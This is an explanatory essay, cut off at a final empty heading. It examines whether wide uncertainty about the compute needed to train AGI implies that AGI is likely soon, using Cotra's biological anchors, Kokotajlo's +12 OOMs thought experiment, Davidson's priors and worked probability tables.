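# Does broad uncertainty about AGI's compute requirement make AGI likely soon?

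## The argument and the terms it uses

Many forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human ability depend on how much computation goes into training an AI system. Nobody knows how much it would take to train an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, and careful estimates differ by many powers of ten. Meanwhile, developers increase the computation used in their biggest training runs about tenfold every year or two. According to the compute argument, if the required amount could lie almost anywhere in a wide range, and developers are moving through that range quickly, they have a good chance of reaching it soon.

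Suppose a lock opens on one whole number from 1 to 20, and nobody has any idea which. A locksmith starts at 1 and works upward, trying seven numbers per decade. The chance that the lock opens in the first decade is 7 in 20, or 35%, so it need not be small even when nobody knows which number is right. The chance depends heavily on the locksmith's speed, though, and would be only 5% at one number per decade.

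The arithmetic is correct, but the example's assumptions could be false. The number might be above 20, or a clue might point to 18 or 19. The locksmith might slow down after four numbers, or the lock might also need a key. We can therefore ask separately whether the compute argument's conclusion follows from its premises, which is a matter of probability, and whether those premises are true, which depends on evidence about AI.

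### The terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros), or about 10^24 FLOP over the first 32 years of life.

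An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so hundredfold growth is two orders of magnitude and threefold growth is about half of one. Differences that look small on this scale can be very large. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates that a Japanese supercomputer performing 10^17 FLOP per second would need 300,000 years to complete a training run of 10^30 FLOP. The same machine would finish 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

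Frontier compute is the FLOP used in the largest AI training run to date. In 2019 it was about 10^23 FLOP, used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took between 8×10^24 and 4×10^25 FLOP. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites this range in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024).

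The compute requirement is the unknown number of FLOP needed to train AGI with the methods of a given year. The definition includes a year because better methods lower the number. Cotra's middle estimate for 2020 methods is near 10^35 FLOP, roughly ten billion times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Effective compute is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude without any new chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw training compute rose by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 (3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude), while effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. A forecaster can count better algorithms as growth in effective compute, as Aschenbrenner does, or as a fall in the compute requirement, as Cotra does, but doing both counts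 the same progress twice.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. In 2020, Cotra thought methods close to those of the day could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour, which would be a large commercial success but far short of AGI. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as the automation of basically all jobs that people could do remotely, although he also says that automating AI research would be enough to set off the later developments he describes.

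Cotra forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose effect is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She associates it with a rise in the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% to about 30% a year. TAI might need less compute than AGI, because systems that lack some human abilities might still transform the economy by working alongside people. Cotra's compute estimates therefore apply only roughly to AGI and, if anything, are somewhat low for it.

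### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI arrives once training compute passes some requirement.
2. Our ignorance of that requirement spans many orders of magnitude, and the span includes the range just ahead of frontier compute.
3. Frontier compute crosses an order of magnitude every year or two.
4. Little delay separates having enough compute from having AGI.

Therefore there is a high chance that AGI arrives soon, within a decade or so.

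Read loosely, the first premise is close to trivial, because with unlimited computation researchers could search through designs until one worked, as the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He thinks people disagree about whether a large but not too large amount would be enough, and he proposes 10^35 FLOP as the threshold. The premise has to make the stronger claim that compute is the scarce ingredient. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* summarises Cotra's framework in these terms, with compute as a key bottleneck and FLOP as the proxy for the date. If AGI instead depends on an idea that nobody has had, the requirement with current methods is enormous and drops abruptly once somebody has the idea. The growth of training runs is a poor guide to when that will happen.

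The premise about ignorance requires a wide range of possible compute requirements that starts low enough for AGI to be possible soon and has a ceiling. Someone who is sure only that the requirement lies between 10^35 and 10^60 FLOP is very ignorant and still expects nothing soon. If the range ran to 10^300, ten orders of magnitude would be a trivial share of it. The researcher Carl Shulman supplied both limits in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. For the lower limit, he said nobody should expect AGI from the computation in a minute of a fruit fly's life. Calculators do beat brains with a tiny fraction of a brain's computation, but only because arithmetic suits computers unusually well. For the upper limit, he said it would be very surprising if engineers could do no better than a brute-force rerun of evolution, which wastes a lot of effort because it tries the same fatal mutations repeatedly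 and stores each generation's learning in a little DNA. Shulman spreads his belief more or less evenly between the two limits, with weight at 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35.

Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), uses Epoch AI figures in which raw training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold. At those rates, raw compute grows by an order of magnitude every 1.8 years and effective compute about every year. Anyone who uses the faster rate must define the requirement by the methods of the starting year and keep it fixed.

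The premise that AGI would follow soon after there is enough compute is easy to overlook, because Cotra builds a short delay into her definition. She asks how much compute would suffice if researchers had about two to five years to work out how to use it. That delay matters little in a forecast that runs to 2100 but a lot in one for 2030. Aschenbrenner, whose date is 2027, has to address the delay directly. He counts "unhobbling" as a separate kind of progress, meaning changes that turn a model's latent ability into useful work, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He concedes that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as FLOP and that unhobbling might not go as far as he expects.

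If all four premises hold, the chance of AGI within a decade is roughly the probability we assign to its compute requirement falling in the range of FLOP that frontier compute will cover in that decade. This inference is sound, but the premises as worded do not determine how large that probability is. Someone could accept all four, assign 5% to that range, and conclude that the chance is 5%. To show that the chance is high, the argument needs a specific probability distribution over the requirement, and the most detailed one is Cotra's.

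### Cotra's 2020 distribution

Cotra uses facts about biology to estimate how much computation training would take. Three of her six estimates assume a neural network that runs on about ten times the computation of a human brain. For these, she multiplies the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, the seconds of experience in one training example, and the number of examples. She calls the length of one example the effective horizon, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, whereas a model that must learn how to pick up a new profession may have to act for months or years before it gets feedback.

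Cotra is most uncertain about the horizon. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and because the compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, this alone spreads her estimate over seven or eight orders of magnitude. The brain's speed is also uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, in another Open Philanthropy report that Alexander summarises, put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

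Cotra derives the other three estimates differently. For one, she starts with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and adjusts upward, because machines learn less efficiently from their data than children do. For another, she keeps the assumptions of brain-like compute to run the model and a long horizon, but assumes only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For evolution, she multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the roughly 10^25 FLOP per second that all nervous systems alive at one time perform, which gives 10^41 FLOP. The per-second figure treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm.

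| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Parameters as numerous as the genome's bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (median 9 hours) | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (median 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
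| Computation over animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

Kokotajlo reads the median of this mixture as roughly 10^35 FLOP, and the weights support this. The three lowest estimates have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon estimate's 30% brings the total to 50% at about 3×10^34 FLOP. This is only a rough sum, because each estimate is a wide distribution that overlaps its neighbours.

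The last row covers the possibility that the requirement exceeds Cotra's evolution-based estimate, to which she gives about 10%. When she turns the distribution into dates, she assumes that in this case TAI does not arrive this century, an assumption she calls somewhat conservative. She could understand someone who put the probability at 25% but could not see how anyone would defend 50%, because existing systems recognise objects and control movement after vastly less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities.

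Cotra also lowers the probability at the bottom of the range. She reasons that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, because AlphaStar cost only about a million dollars and the reward would have been vast. So she sets the probability below 10^23 to about zero, discounts the range from 10^23 to 10^27 by an amount that shrinks as compute rises, and leaves everything above 10^27 unchanged. This removes about 30% of the lifetime estimate's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon estimate's. The discounted range lay just ahead of the frontier in 2020, so the cut lowers the probability her distribution gives to the first few orders of magnitude beyond AlphaStar.

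Cotra's weights are judgments, as she acknowledges, and another analyst could move ten points from one row to another without contradicting any measurement. The breadth of the distribution is harder to dispute than its exact centre, because it comes from a disagreement about horizons that researchers in 2020 could not settle. She reports that differing intuitions about horizons drove much of the disagreement about dates among the people she spoke to.

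### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The main statements of the argument date from 2021 to 2024. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo used a thought experiment about a trillionfold increase in computing power to argue that Cotra should have put far more of her probability below 10^35. Shulman gave the whole inference in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that frontier compute would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years or somewhat more, so anyone who spreads their probability evenly over them should put half of it on that period, conditional on humans ever building AGI. The main text of Aschenbrenner's 2024 version extrapolates from the leap in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and could stand without an appeal to ignorance. He makes the compute argument in an addendum headed "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust".

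Some critics reply that a forecaster who knows nothing about AGI should spread probability over calendar years, which gives no special weight to the decade when training runs grow fastest. Aschenbrenner admits that he used to find it unreasonable to privilege this decade. Other critics deny that compute determines when AGI arrives. Alexander illustrates this objection with a Victorian scientist who expects space travel once ships are as big as the moon. The second objection does not necessarily imply a later date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects Cotra's method, expected AGI earlier than she did because he thought researchers would find a new approach before the old one had time to succeed.

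## How a spread over compute becomes a probability per year

The locksmith's 35% came from multiplying two numbers, a 5% chance for each position on the lock and seven positions tried per decade. The compute argument multiplies in the same way, with orders of magnitude in place of positions:

probability of AGI per year = probability per OOM × OOMs crossed per year

If a forecaster puts 5% on each OOM just ahead of frontier compute, and developers cross 0.7 of an OOM a year, the chance of AGI in a given year is 3.5%. The 5% is the forecaster's belief about how hard AGI is, while the 0.7 depends on what companies spend, how good their chips are and, if the forecaster counts effective compute, how fast algorithms improve. Two people who agree about how hard AGI is can still disagree about when it will arrive because they expect compute to grow at different rates.

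### The rule as a formula

Let x(t) be the base-10 logarithm of frontier compute at time t, so that x goes up by one whenever frontier compute grows tenfold. Let X be the base-10 logarithm of the compute requirement, and let T be the date on which AGI arrives. If AGI arrives as soon as frontier compute reaches the requirement, then AGI has arrived by time t exactly when X is no larger than x(t). These two events always occur together, so they have the same probability:

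P(T ≤ t) = P(X ≤ x(t))

Now write f_X for the probability per OOM at a given level of compute, f_T for the probability per year at a given date, and x′(t) for the crossing rate. Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

f_T(t) = f_X(x(t)) · x′(t)

This is the standard change-of-variables rule, and it requires only that x never falls, which is true of any record. The total probability over a longer period depends only on the distance covered. A decade in which developers cross 0.7 OOM every year has the same total probability as one in which they cross six OOMs in the first five years and one in the next five, although most of the second decade's probability falls in the early years.

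The formula gives zero probability to any year in which x does not rise. This is wrong if x counts only raw FLOP, because researchers would still find better methods on the same machines. Forecasters who use the formula must therefore measure x in effective compute or let the requirement fall as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses effective compute. Users adjust investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, the pace of algorithmic progress and the distribution over the compute requirement. The model calculates the physical FLOP available each year from investment and hardware, adjusts it for algorithmic progress, and gives a probability of TAI for each year.

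The rule can also be used to check a published forecast. Epoch AI reports that Cotra's model gave about 8% for TAI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, which is 39 points in twenty years, or about two points a year. For the years after 2025, Cotra expected spending on training to double every two years (0.15 OOM a year), the price of computation to halve every two and a half years (0.12) and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years (0.10 to 0.15). These add up to about 0.4 OOM a year. Dividing two points by 0.4 gives about 5% per OOM, the same as an even spread over twenty OOMs. The check is rough, since she also assumed that spending would stop at 1% of the largest economy's output and that hardware would stop improving after six OOMs. It does show how much her forecast depended on the growth rate, since at 0.7 OOM a year the same beliefs about the requirement would have produced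 about 3.5 points a year.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he changed his mind about timelines by spreading his uncertainty over OOMs of effective compute instead of over years. He writes that Moore's law delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade in its best years, whereas he expected about five in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over this decade. If AGI's compute requirement had a 5% chance of falling in each OOM, the probability of reaching it would be 5% to 7.5% in a decade of Moore's law and 50% in a decade of ten OOMs.

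Aschenbrenner also claims that the single most likely year for AGI should "certainly" fall late in this decade or so, because growth will slow afterwards. This follows if the probability per OOM is flat. If it rises with distance, the most likely year depends on whether f_X rises faster than x′ falls. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred ten OOMs ahead. With a standard deviation of 3 OOMs (about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre), an OOM at the centre is four times as likely to contain the requirement as one five OOMs from today, so growth would have to slow more than fourfold between the two for the earlier years to be likelier. With a standard deviation of 7 OOMs, a slowdown of about a quarter is enough. Aschenbrenner's claim about the peak therefore needs a broad distribution as well as a slowdown. His claim that people can reasonably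 disagree about the median is easier to defend.

This arithmetic gives no information about f_X itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the structure of compute models is grounded in measurable quantities, but notes that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". The formula does not correct errors in that step.

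### An even spread over the remaining range

The simplest distribution to use with the rule is the log-uniform one, which gives every OOM in a range the same probability. Suppose frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a rate between the raw and effective growth rates that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses. The base-10 logarithm of five is 0.70, so developers cross 0.7 OOM a year and seven OOMs in a decade. If the requirement could still lie in any of n OOMs, each has probability 1/n, and the probability of reaching the requirement within the decade is 7/n.

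Some of the probability should go to the possibility that no reachable amount of compute would be enough with the methods in question. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes Cotra's framework as leaving room for this possibility, and Cotra gave it 10%. Setting aside 10% multiplies every figure by 0.9, and setting aside 20% multiplies it by 0.8.

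| OOMs still possible | Probability per OOM | Probability in the first year | Share of the next decade | Share with 10% for "no reachable amount" | Share with 20% for "no reachable amount" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| 35 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 14% | 13% | 11% |

The probability-per-OOM and first-year columns are calculated with the bucket empty. Shulman's conditional estimate of about a half corresponds to the top row with the bucket empty. Cotra's evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which helps show which rows are realistic, lies about 16 OOMs above GPT-4. An even spread from GPT-4 to that estimate would give a 44% probability of AGI in a decade. A forecaster would have to take seriously a requirement of 10^75 FLOP to reach the 50-OOM row.

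Greater uncertainty about the compute requirement lowers the probability throughout this table, so the argument depends on an upper limit to the range. Halving the crossing rate has the same effect on the decade's share as doubling the range.

With an even spread, uncertainty about how fast compute will grow doesn't change the probability of AGI as long as average growth is the same and compute never passes the top of the range. If developers are equally likely to cross four or ten OOMs in the next decade, the average is seven, and a spread over 20 OOMs gives 35%, the same as if they were certain to cross seven.

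A constant delay between having enough compute and having AGI lowers the probability only by widening the range where the requirement might lie. Suppose researchers take five years to turn sufficient compute into AGI, the upper end of Cotra's allowance. The absence of AGI today then doesn't rule out the 3.5 OOMs that developers crossed in the last five years, because the requirement might lie there, with researchers still working on it. The range is 23.5 OOMs wide instead of 20, the decade still accounts for seven of them, and the share falls from 35% to 30%. With a two-year delay it is 33%. Subtracting five years from the decade, which would leave 3.5 OOMs and a share of 17.5%, overstates the effect because it ignores the OOMs already crossed. A delay that gets longer would lower the probability much more.

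### What the absence of AGI so far implies

All of these shares are conditional on AGI not having arrived. The natural quantity for that condition is the hazard, the chance that AGI arrives in the next interval given that it has not arrived before. The hazard per OOM is the probability per OOM divided by the probability that remains, h_X(x) = f_X(x) / P(X > x), and it becomes a hazard per year in the same way as before:

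h_T(t) = h_X(x(t)) · x′(t)

Under an even spread over 20 OOMs, the hazard begins at 5% per OOM. Once developers have crossed seven OOMs without reaching AGI, 13 remain and the hazard is 1 in 13, or 7.7% per OOM. At 0.7 OOM a year, the yearly hazard rises from 3.5% to 5.4%. It rises because the range has a top, so each OOM crossed without AGI leaves fewer where the requirement could lie.

A forecaster who doubts that the range has an upper limit might prefer a constant hazard. Kokotajlo describes this way of spreading uncertainty in an online discussion of how much research superintelligent AIs would need to develop nanotechnology. The first OOM of extra research gets 5% of the probability, the second gets 5% of what is left, and so on. The same scheme can be applied to training compute. Seven OOMs at 5% each give 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%, slightly less than the 35% from an even spread over twenty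 OOMs. The median requirement is then about 13.5 OOMs ahead, and it stays that far ahead however much compute developers add without reaching AGI, because the hazard remains 5%.

The hazard can also fall. Tom Davidson worked out a family of such hazards in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He treats the search for AGI as a series of trials with an unknown, constant chance of success, and puts a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) over that chance. Each failed trial lowers the hazard because it is evidence that the chance is small. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how a parameter called the number of virtual successes controls how quickly the hazard falls. After a hundred failures, a hazard that started at 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 with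 one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

A trial can be a calendar year, but Davidson also considers defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. An OOM contains about 231 such increases, so a year of fivefold growth contains about 162 trials and a year of flat compute contains none. Under this definition, the hazard per year is again the hazard per unit of compute multiplied by the crossing rate.

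The choice between these hazards depends on what a forecaster infers from failure. Under an even spread with a top, failure means that the requirement lies closer to the end of the range, whereas in Davidson's scheme it means that the problem is harder than it looked. The "no reachable amount" bucket brings some of his pessimism into the even spread. With 20% in the bucket and 80% spread over 20 OOMs, seven OOMs without success eliminate 28 of the 80 points. The bucket then holds 20 of the remaining 72 points, or 28%, and the chance of success in the next seven OOMs is 39%, compared with 54% if the bucket had been empty from the start.

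### Bell curves, and the limit on what breadth can do

Most forecasters have a best guess with some spread around it, and few believe that every OOM up to a sharp edge is equally likely. Cotra, for example, had a spread around a median about ten OOMs above GPT-4. A bell curve over OOMs is a simple model of such a belief, and it shows what happens when the spread grows while the best guess stays fixed.

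Suppose the curve's centre lies ten OOMs ahead of frontier compute, developers cross seven OOMs in the decade, and the part of the curve below today's frontier is ruled out because AGI has not arrived. The chance of AGI in the decade is then the area between 0 and 7 divided by the area above 0. If the standard deviation is 5, the area is 27.4% below 7 and 2.3% below 0. The difference, 25.1%, divided by the 97.7% above 0, gives 25.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other widths and for a centre four OOMs ahead.

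| Standard deviation (OOMs) | Chance of AGI in the decade, centre 10 OOMs ahead | Chance of AGI in the decade, centre 4 OOMs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | over 99% |
| 3 | 16% | 83% |
| 5 | 26% | 65% |
| 7 | 28% | 53% |
| 10 | 27% | 42% |
| 20 | 19% | 24% |

With the centre ten OOMs ahead, widening a very narrow curve to a standard deviation of 3 raises the chance from one in 750 to one in six. Whether a curve as narrow as the one in the top row could be justified depends on the evidence, not on this arithmetic. Beyond a standard deviation of about 5, extra width adds little. The chance peaks at 28% at a standard deviation of about 7 and then declines, because a very wide curve puts most of its extra probability on amounts of compute that developers will not reach for many decades. With a standard deviation of 20, about 45% of the probability lies more than 20 OOMs ahead, and dropping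 the part of the curve below today's frontier moves the median from ten OOMs ahead to about 18.

The peak depends on where the centre is. With the centre 15 OOMs ahead, no width gives a decade more than about 17%.

This ceiling does not depend much on the distribution being a bell curve. Suppose a forecaster's median is m OOMs ahead and each OOM up to the median is at least as likely as the one before. Half of the probability lies below the median, and the first k OOMs get no more than their proportional share of that half, so the chance that the requirement falls within them is at most half of k/m. For a median ten OOMs ahead and seven OOMs crossed, the limit is 35%. Only a curve that is flat up to its median reaches this limit, as an even spread over 20 OOMs does. To exceed it, a forecaster must think that nearer OOMs are likelier than farther ones, which is a substantive claim about how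 close current systems are and needs its own evidence.

In the right-hand column, the centre is within the decade's reach, so a wider spread only lowers the probability of AGI within ten years. Someone confident that AGI needs four more OOMs should be almost certain of it in that time. Doubt about that estimate shifts some probability from compute levels that developers will reach to levels they will not. At a standard deviation of 10, the probability has fallen from over 99% to 42%. Broad uncertainty can therefore make early AGI either more or less likely, depending on whether the forecaster's best guess lies outside or inside the range that developers are about to cross. People who argue that broad uncertainty implies short timelines usually have in mind an opponent whose best guess is far beyond that range.

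Uncertainty about the growth rate did not affect the probability under an even spread, but it does under a bell curve. A curve centred ten OOMs ahead with a standard deviation of three OOMs gives 16% if developers cross exactly seven OOMs. If they are equally likely to cross four or ten, the probability rises to 26%, the average of about 2% for four OOMs and 50% for ten. A forecaster who uses only a central growth rate will therefore understate the near-term probability whenever the curve is still getting steeper at the point developers are expected to reach.

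### What "high" can mean

People who accept the compute argument conclude that the chance of AGI soon is high, but they do not always mean the same thing by "high."

They may mean high compared with a narrow forecast that puts AGI far away. Someone who thinks AGI needs ten more OOMs of compute, with a standard deviation of 1, assigns about 0.1% to the next decade. Widening the standard deviation to 5 raises this to 26%, without any new evidence that AI is close to human ability. That is a very large difference for anyone deciding whether to prepare at all. Even at 26%, there is about a three-in-four chance that the decade passes without AGI.

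Or they may mean high compared with a calendar-time prior. Davidson's report allows a direct comparison because he varied the kind of trial while keeping the start of the search at 1956 and the number of virtual successes at one. According to Epoch AI, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% (range 1.5% to 9%) with calendar years as trials and 15% (range 2% to 25%) with increases in compute as trials. Using compute roughly quadrupled the central estimate but barely changed the low end of the range. Trials based on the total amount of research done gave 8%, which was also his overall estimate. A flat calendar prior looks odd when converted to the compute scale with the change-of-variables rule, because it implies that the OOMs developers cross fastest are the least likely to contain the requirement.

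Cotra's forecast is also high by comparison. A table of published forecasts in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her best guess for TAI by 2036 as 18%, compared with 8% in Davidson's report. Her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%, which is still below one half.

Finally, "likely" may mean more likely than not, which requires much more than ignorance. With an even spread and growth of seven OOMs a decade, the remaining range must be narrower than 14 OOMs for the probability within a decade to exceed one half. If 10% of the probability goes to "no reachable amount", the range must be narrower than 12.6 OOMs, and if 20% does, narrower than about 11. A bell curve centred ten OOMs ahead gives a probability below one half at any width. Faster growth would raise the probability above one half, and this is the source of Aschenbrenner's confidence. If developers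 cross more than ten OOMs in a decade, they pass the middle of a 20-OOM range.

A forecast can give transformative AI a better than even chance of arriving within several years and still be broad. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution for transformative AI by US presidential term. It gives 28% to the current term and 35% to the next, for a total of 63% by January 2033, and leaves 24% for dates after January 2037. At 0.7 OOM a year, compute would grow by about 4.4 OOMs from October 2026 to January 2033. An even spread would assign 63% to those 4.4 OOMs only if the entire range were seven OOMs wide. So a forecaster with Kokotajlo's numbers must believe that the requirement is probably close, or that growth will be much faster than fivefold a year, or some of each.

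## Whether belief can be concentrated far from today's compute

The compute argument has little force against anyone who can justify believing that AGI's compute requirement lies in a narrow range far above today's frontier. Kokotajlo tries to show that nobody can justify this. He starts from an amount of compute so large that he thinks it would almost certainly be enough, then works back to smaller amounts.

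### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers still have only the ideas of 2016 to 2020. DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP on its StarCraft player instead of 10^23, and ordinary projects grow from 10^20 FLOP to 10^32. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that TAI appears by the end of 2020. A reader's answer is in effect a probability that the requirement with 2020 methods is at most 10^35 FLOP, which is twelve OOMs above the largest training runs of 2020, or "+12". Likewise, +6 means 10^29 FLOP.

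Kokotajlo describes five projects that such a budget would allow.

- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It learns the 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store and also practises predicting missing words, images and video, for about 10^34 FLOP. The real AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.
- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model that has nearly a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. Programmers chain calls to the model into "bureaucracies", in which some calls split a task into parts, some do the parts and others assemble the results. An evolutionary search then breeds 50,000 of these bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
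- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a simulated world. Since Cotra put the cost of evolution at 10^41 FLOP, the simulation has to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggests starting from large-brained land animals, making big brains cheap to grow, and feeding creatures that solve puzzles.
- Skunkworks is engineering software that simulates designs in a million times more detail than today's and tries a thousand variants of each over a thousand generations.
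- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain. Researchers fill the gaps with biologically plausible guesses and simulate a year of the brain's activity for about 10^25 FLOP. They then search through 100,000 generations of 100,000 variants.

Kokotajlo's answer is 90%. He says his unadjusted view would be 99%, but he lowered it out of respect for other people's judgment and to allow for possibilities he had not thought of. In later discussion, when he had a clearer idea of how the projects might fail, he put the figure at 80% to 90%. Researchers had found that language models improve in a regular way as training compute grows, but he gave about a 20% chance that the improvement would level off within six OOMs. In that case, Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably both fail.

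If five projects were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. These five are far from independent, since most of them rely on very large neural networks getting steadily more capable.

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist liked the question but not the answers. Forecasters usually start from a technology and estimate how much compute it would need, without checking whether anyone with that much compute would spend it that way. Starting from a compute budget avoids this mistake. But nostalgebraist complained that the five examples list inputs and leave the reader to supply the outcomes. Skunkworks amounts to the claim that more compute would help with engineering simulations. GPT-3's training compute would already have been enough to run a small version of Amp(GPT-7), with 10,000 calls per run instead of 100 million, and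 about 1,600 bureaucracies bred for about 1,600 generations. Nobody had built this version, and nobody could say what it would do. The full version's numbers are more impressive, but there is no explanation of what the extra search would achieve.

Kokotajlo's compute estimate for that search is also flawed because, as another reader noticed, it counts each call to the model as a single token (a word or piece of a word). At a thousand tokens per call, the search would take about 5×10^37 FLOP, five hundred times the fairy's budget. A smaller search could fit, but that would raise nostalgebraist's question again, because nobody knows how large the search needs to be.

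The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that people could test Neuromorph cheaply on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, yet he had not heard of anyone producing a convincing simulated worm. A search over 10,000 simulated worms, each living for a day, would take about 3×10^17 FLOP, or roughly three dollars. Kokotajlo replied that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, because a genome can specify each of 302 neurons individually but not each of billions. Shah answered that even a task a hundred times harder would cost only three hundred dollars. Kokotajlo rated Neuromorph the least promising of the five, though still above 50%. Shah also argued more broadly, using Cotra's own reasoning, that engineers seldom improve much on evolution's designs and that the brain's design requires a lot of compute, so reproducing it with 2020 technology might well take more than twelve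 extra OOMs.

None of this yields a measured probability. Estimates of 50% (the figure from Cotra's distribution), 65% and 80% are all reasonable. The projects do show that 10^35 FLOP is an enormous amount of compute, and that an estimate of 10% needs a lot of justification.

### From twelve OOMs back to six

Confidence that +12 would suffice affects forecasts only if it also justifies some confidence in amounts that developers will reach soon. Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to reach +12 soon, but he argued that someone who is 80% sure that +12 would suffice should be about 40% sure that +6 would.

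He began with a rough adjustment to Cotra's distribution. He raised every probability below 10^35 FLOP in proportion, and lowered those above it, until 80% of the total lay below that line instead of 50%. This multiplies each probability below the line by 1.6, so Cotra's 30% mark becomes the 48% mark. The new median therefore falls at about the date of the old 30% mark, a little after 2040 instead of a little after 2050.

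Kokotajlo called the resulting curve "obviously silly" because it drops abruptly at 10^35 FLOP. The adjustment multiplies probabilities just below that point by 1.6 and those just above it by 0.4, creating a fourfold drop. Nobody has evidence that 10^35 FLOP is a natural boundary. A more sensible curve would start falling before that point, which would move probability toward lower compute requirements. He therefore thought the shift to 2040 was conservative.

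Kokotajlo then drew the curve of someone who accepts an 80% chance that 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute would be enough for AGI, but who resists short timelines and gives only 20% to the first six. That leaves 60 percentage points for the next six OOMs, or ten per OOM. The curve has to fall quickly after +12, because only 20 points remain for all larger amounts, including two for the possibility that even rerunning evolution would fail. He asked why anyone should think a requirement of +11 OOMs so much more likely than +13, when nobody has ever used a computer of either size.

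The table uses bell curves to show how far this point holds. It gives the chance that +6 would suffice, according to forecasters with the stated confidence that +12 would. As before, the calculation drops the part of each curve below the frontier, in this case the 2020 frontier.

| Standard deviation (OOMs) | 50% sure of +12 | 65% sure of +12 | 80% sure of +12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
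| 3 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 5 | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 15% | 24% | 39% |

The top row shows that comparing +11 with +5 is a better test than comparing it with +13. With a standard deviation of two OOMs and 80% confidence in +12, the curve has no sharp drop, and +11 is only 1.8 times as likely as +13. But +11 is about sixty times as likely as +5. A forecaster who holds this belief has to defend that sixtyfold ratio, and it is hard to see what evidence could support it. Cotra's estimates suggest that a defensible belief should be wider. The medians of her six estimates, with her weights, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOMs, before counting the considerable width of each estimate.

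With a standard deviation of four to six OOMs, 80% confidence in +12 implies 25% to 39% for +6, so Kokotajlo's 40% is at the top of the range. In a later discussion he made a weaker claim that is easier to defend than his original one. He said that someone with 80% by +12 should have at least 50% by +9 and perhaps 25% by +6, which is almost exactly what a standard deviation of four gives.

The probability assigned to +12 matters as much as the width of the distribution. With a standard deviation of four, lowering that probability from 80% to 50% cuts the chance for +6 from 25% to 7%. The smoothness argument therefore gives Cotra little reason to change her forecast unless she first raises her figure for +12 because of the five projects.

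### Carlsmith's numbers

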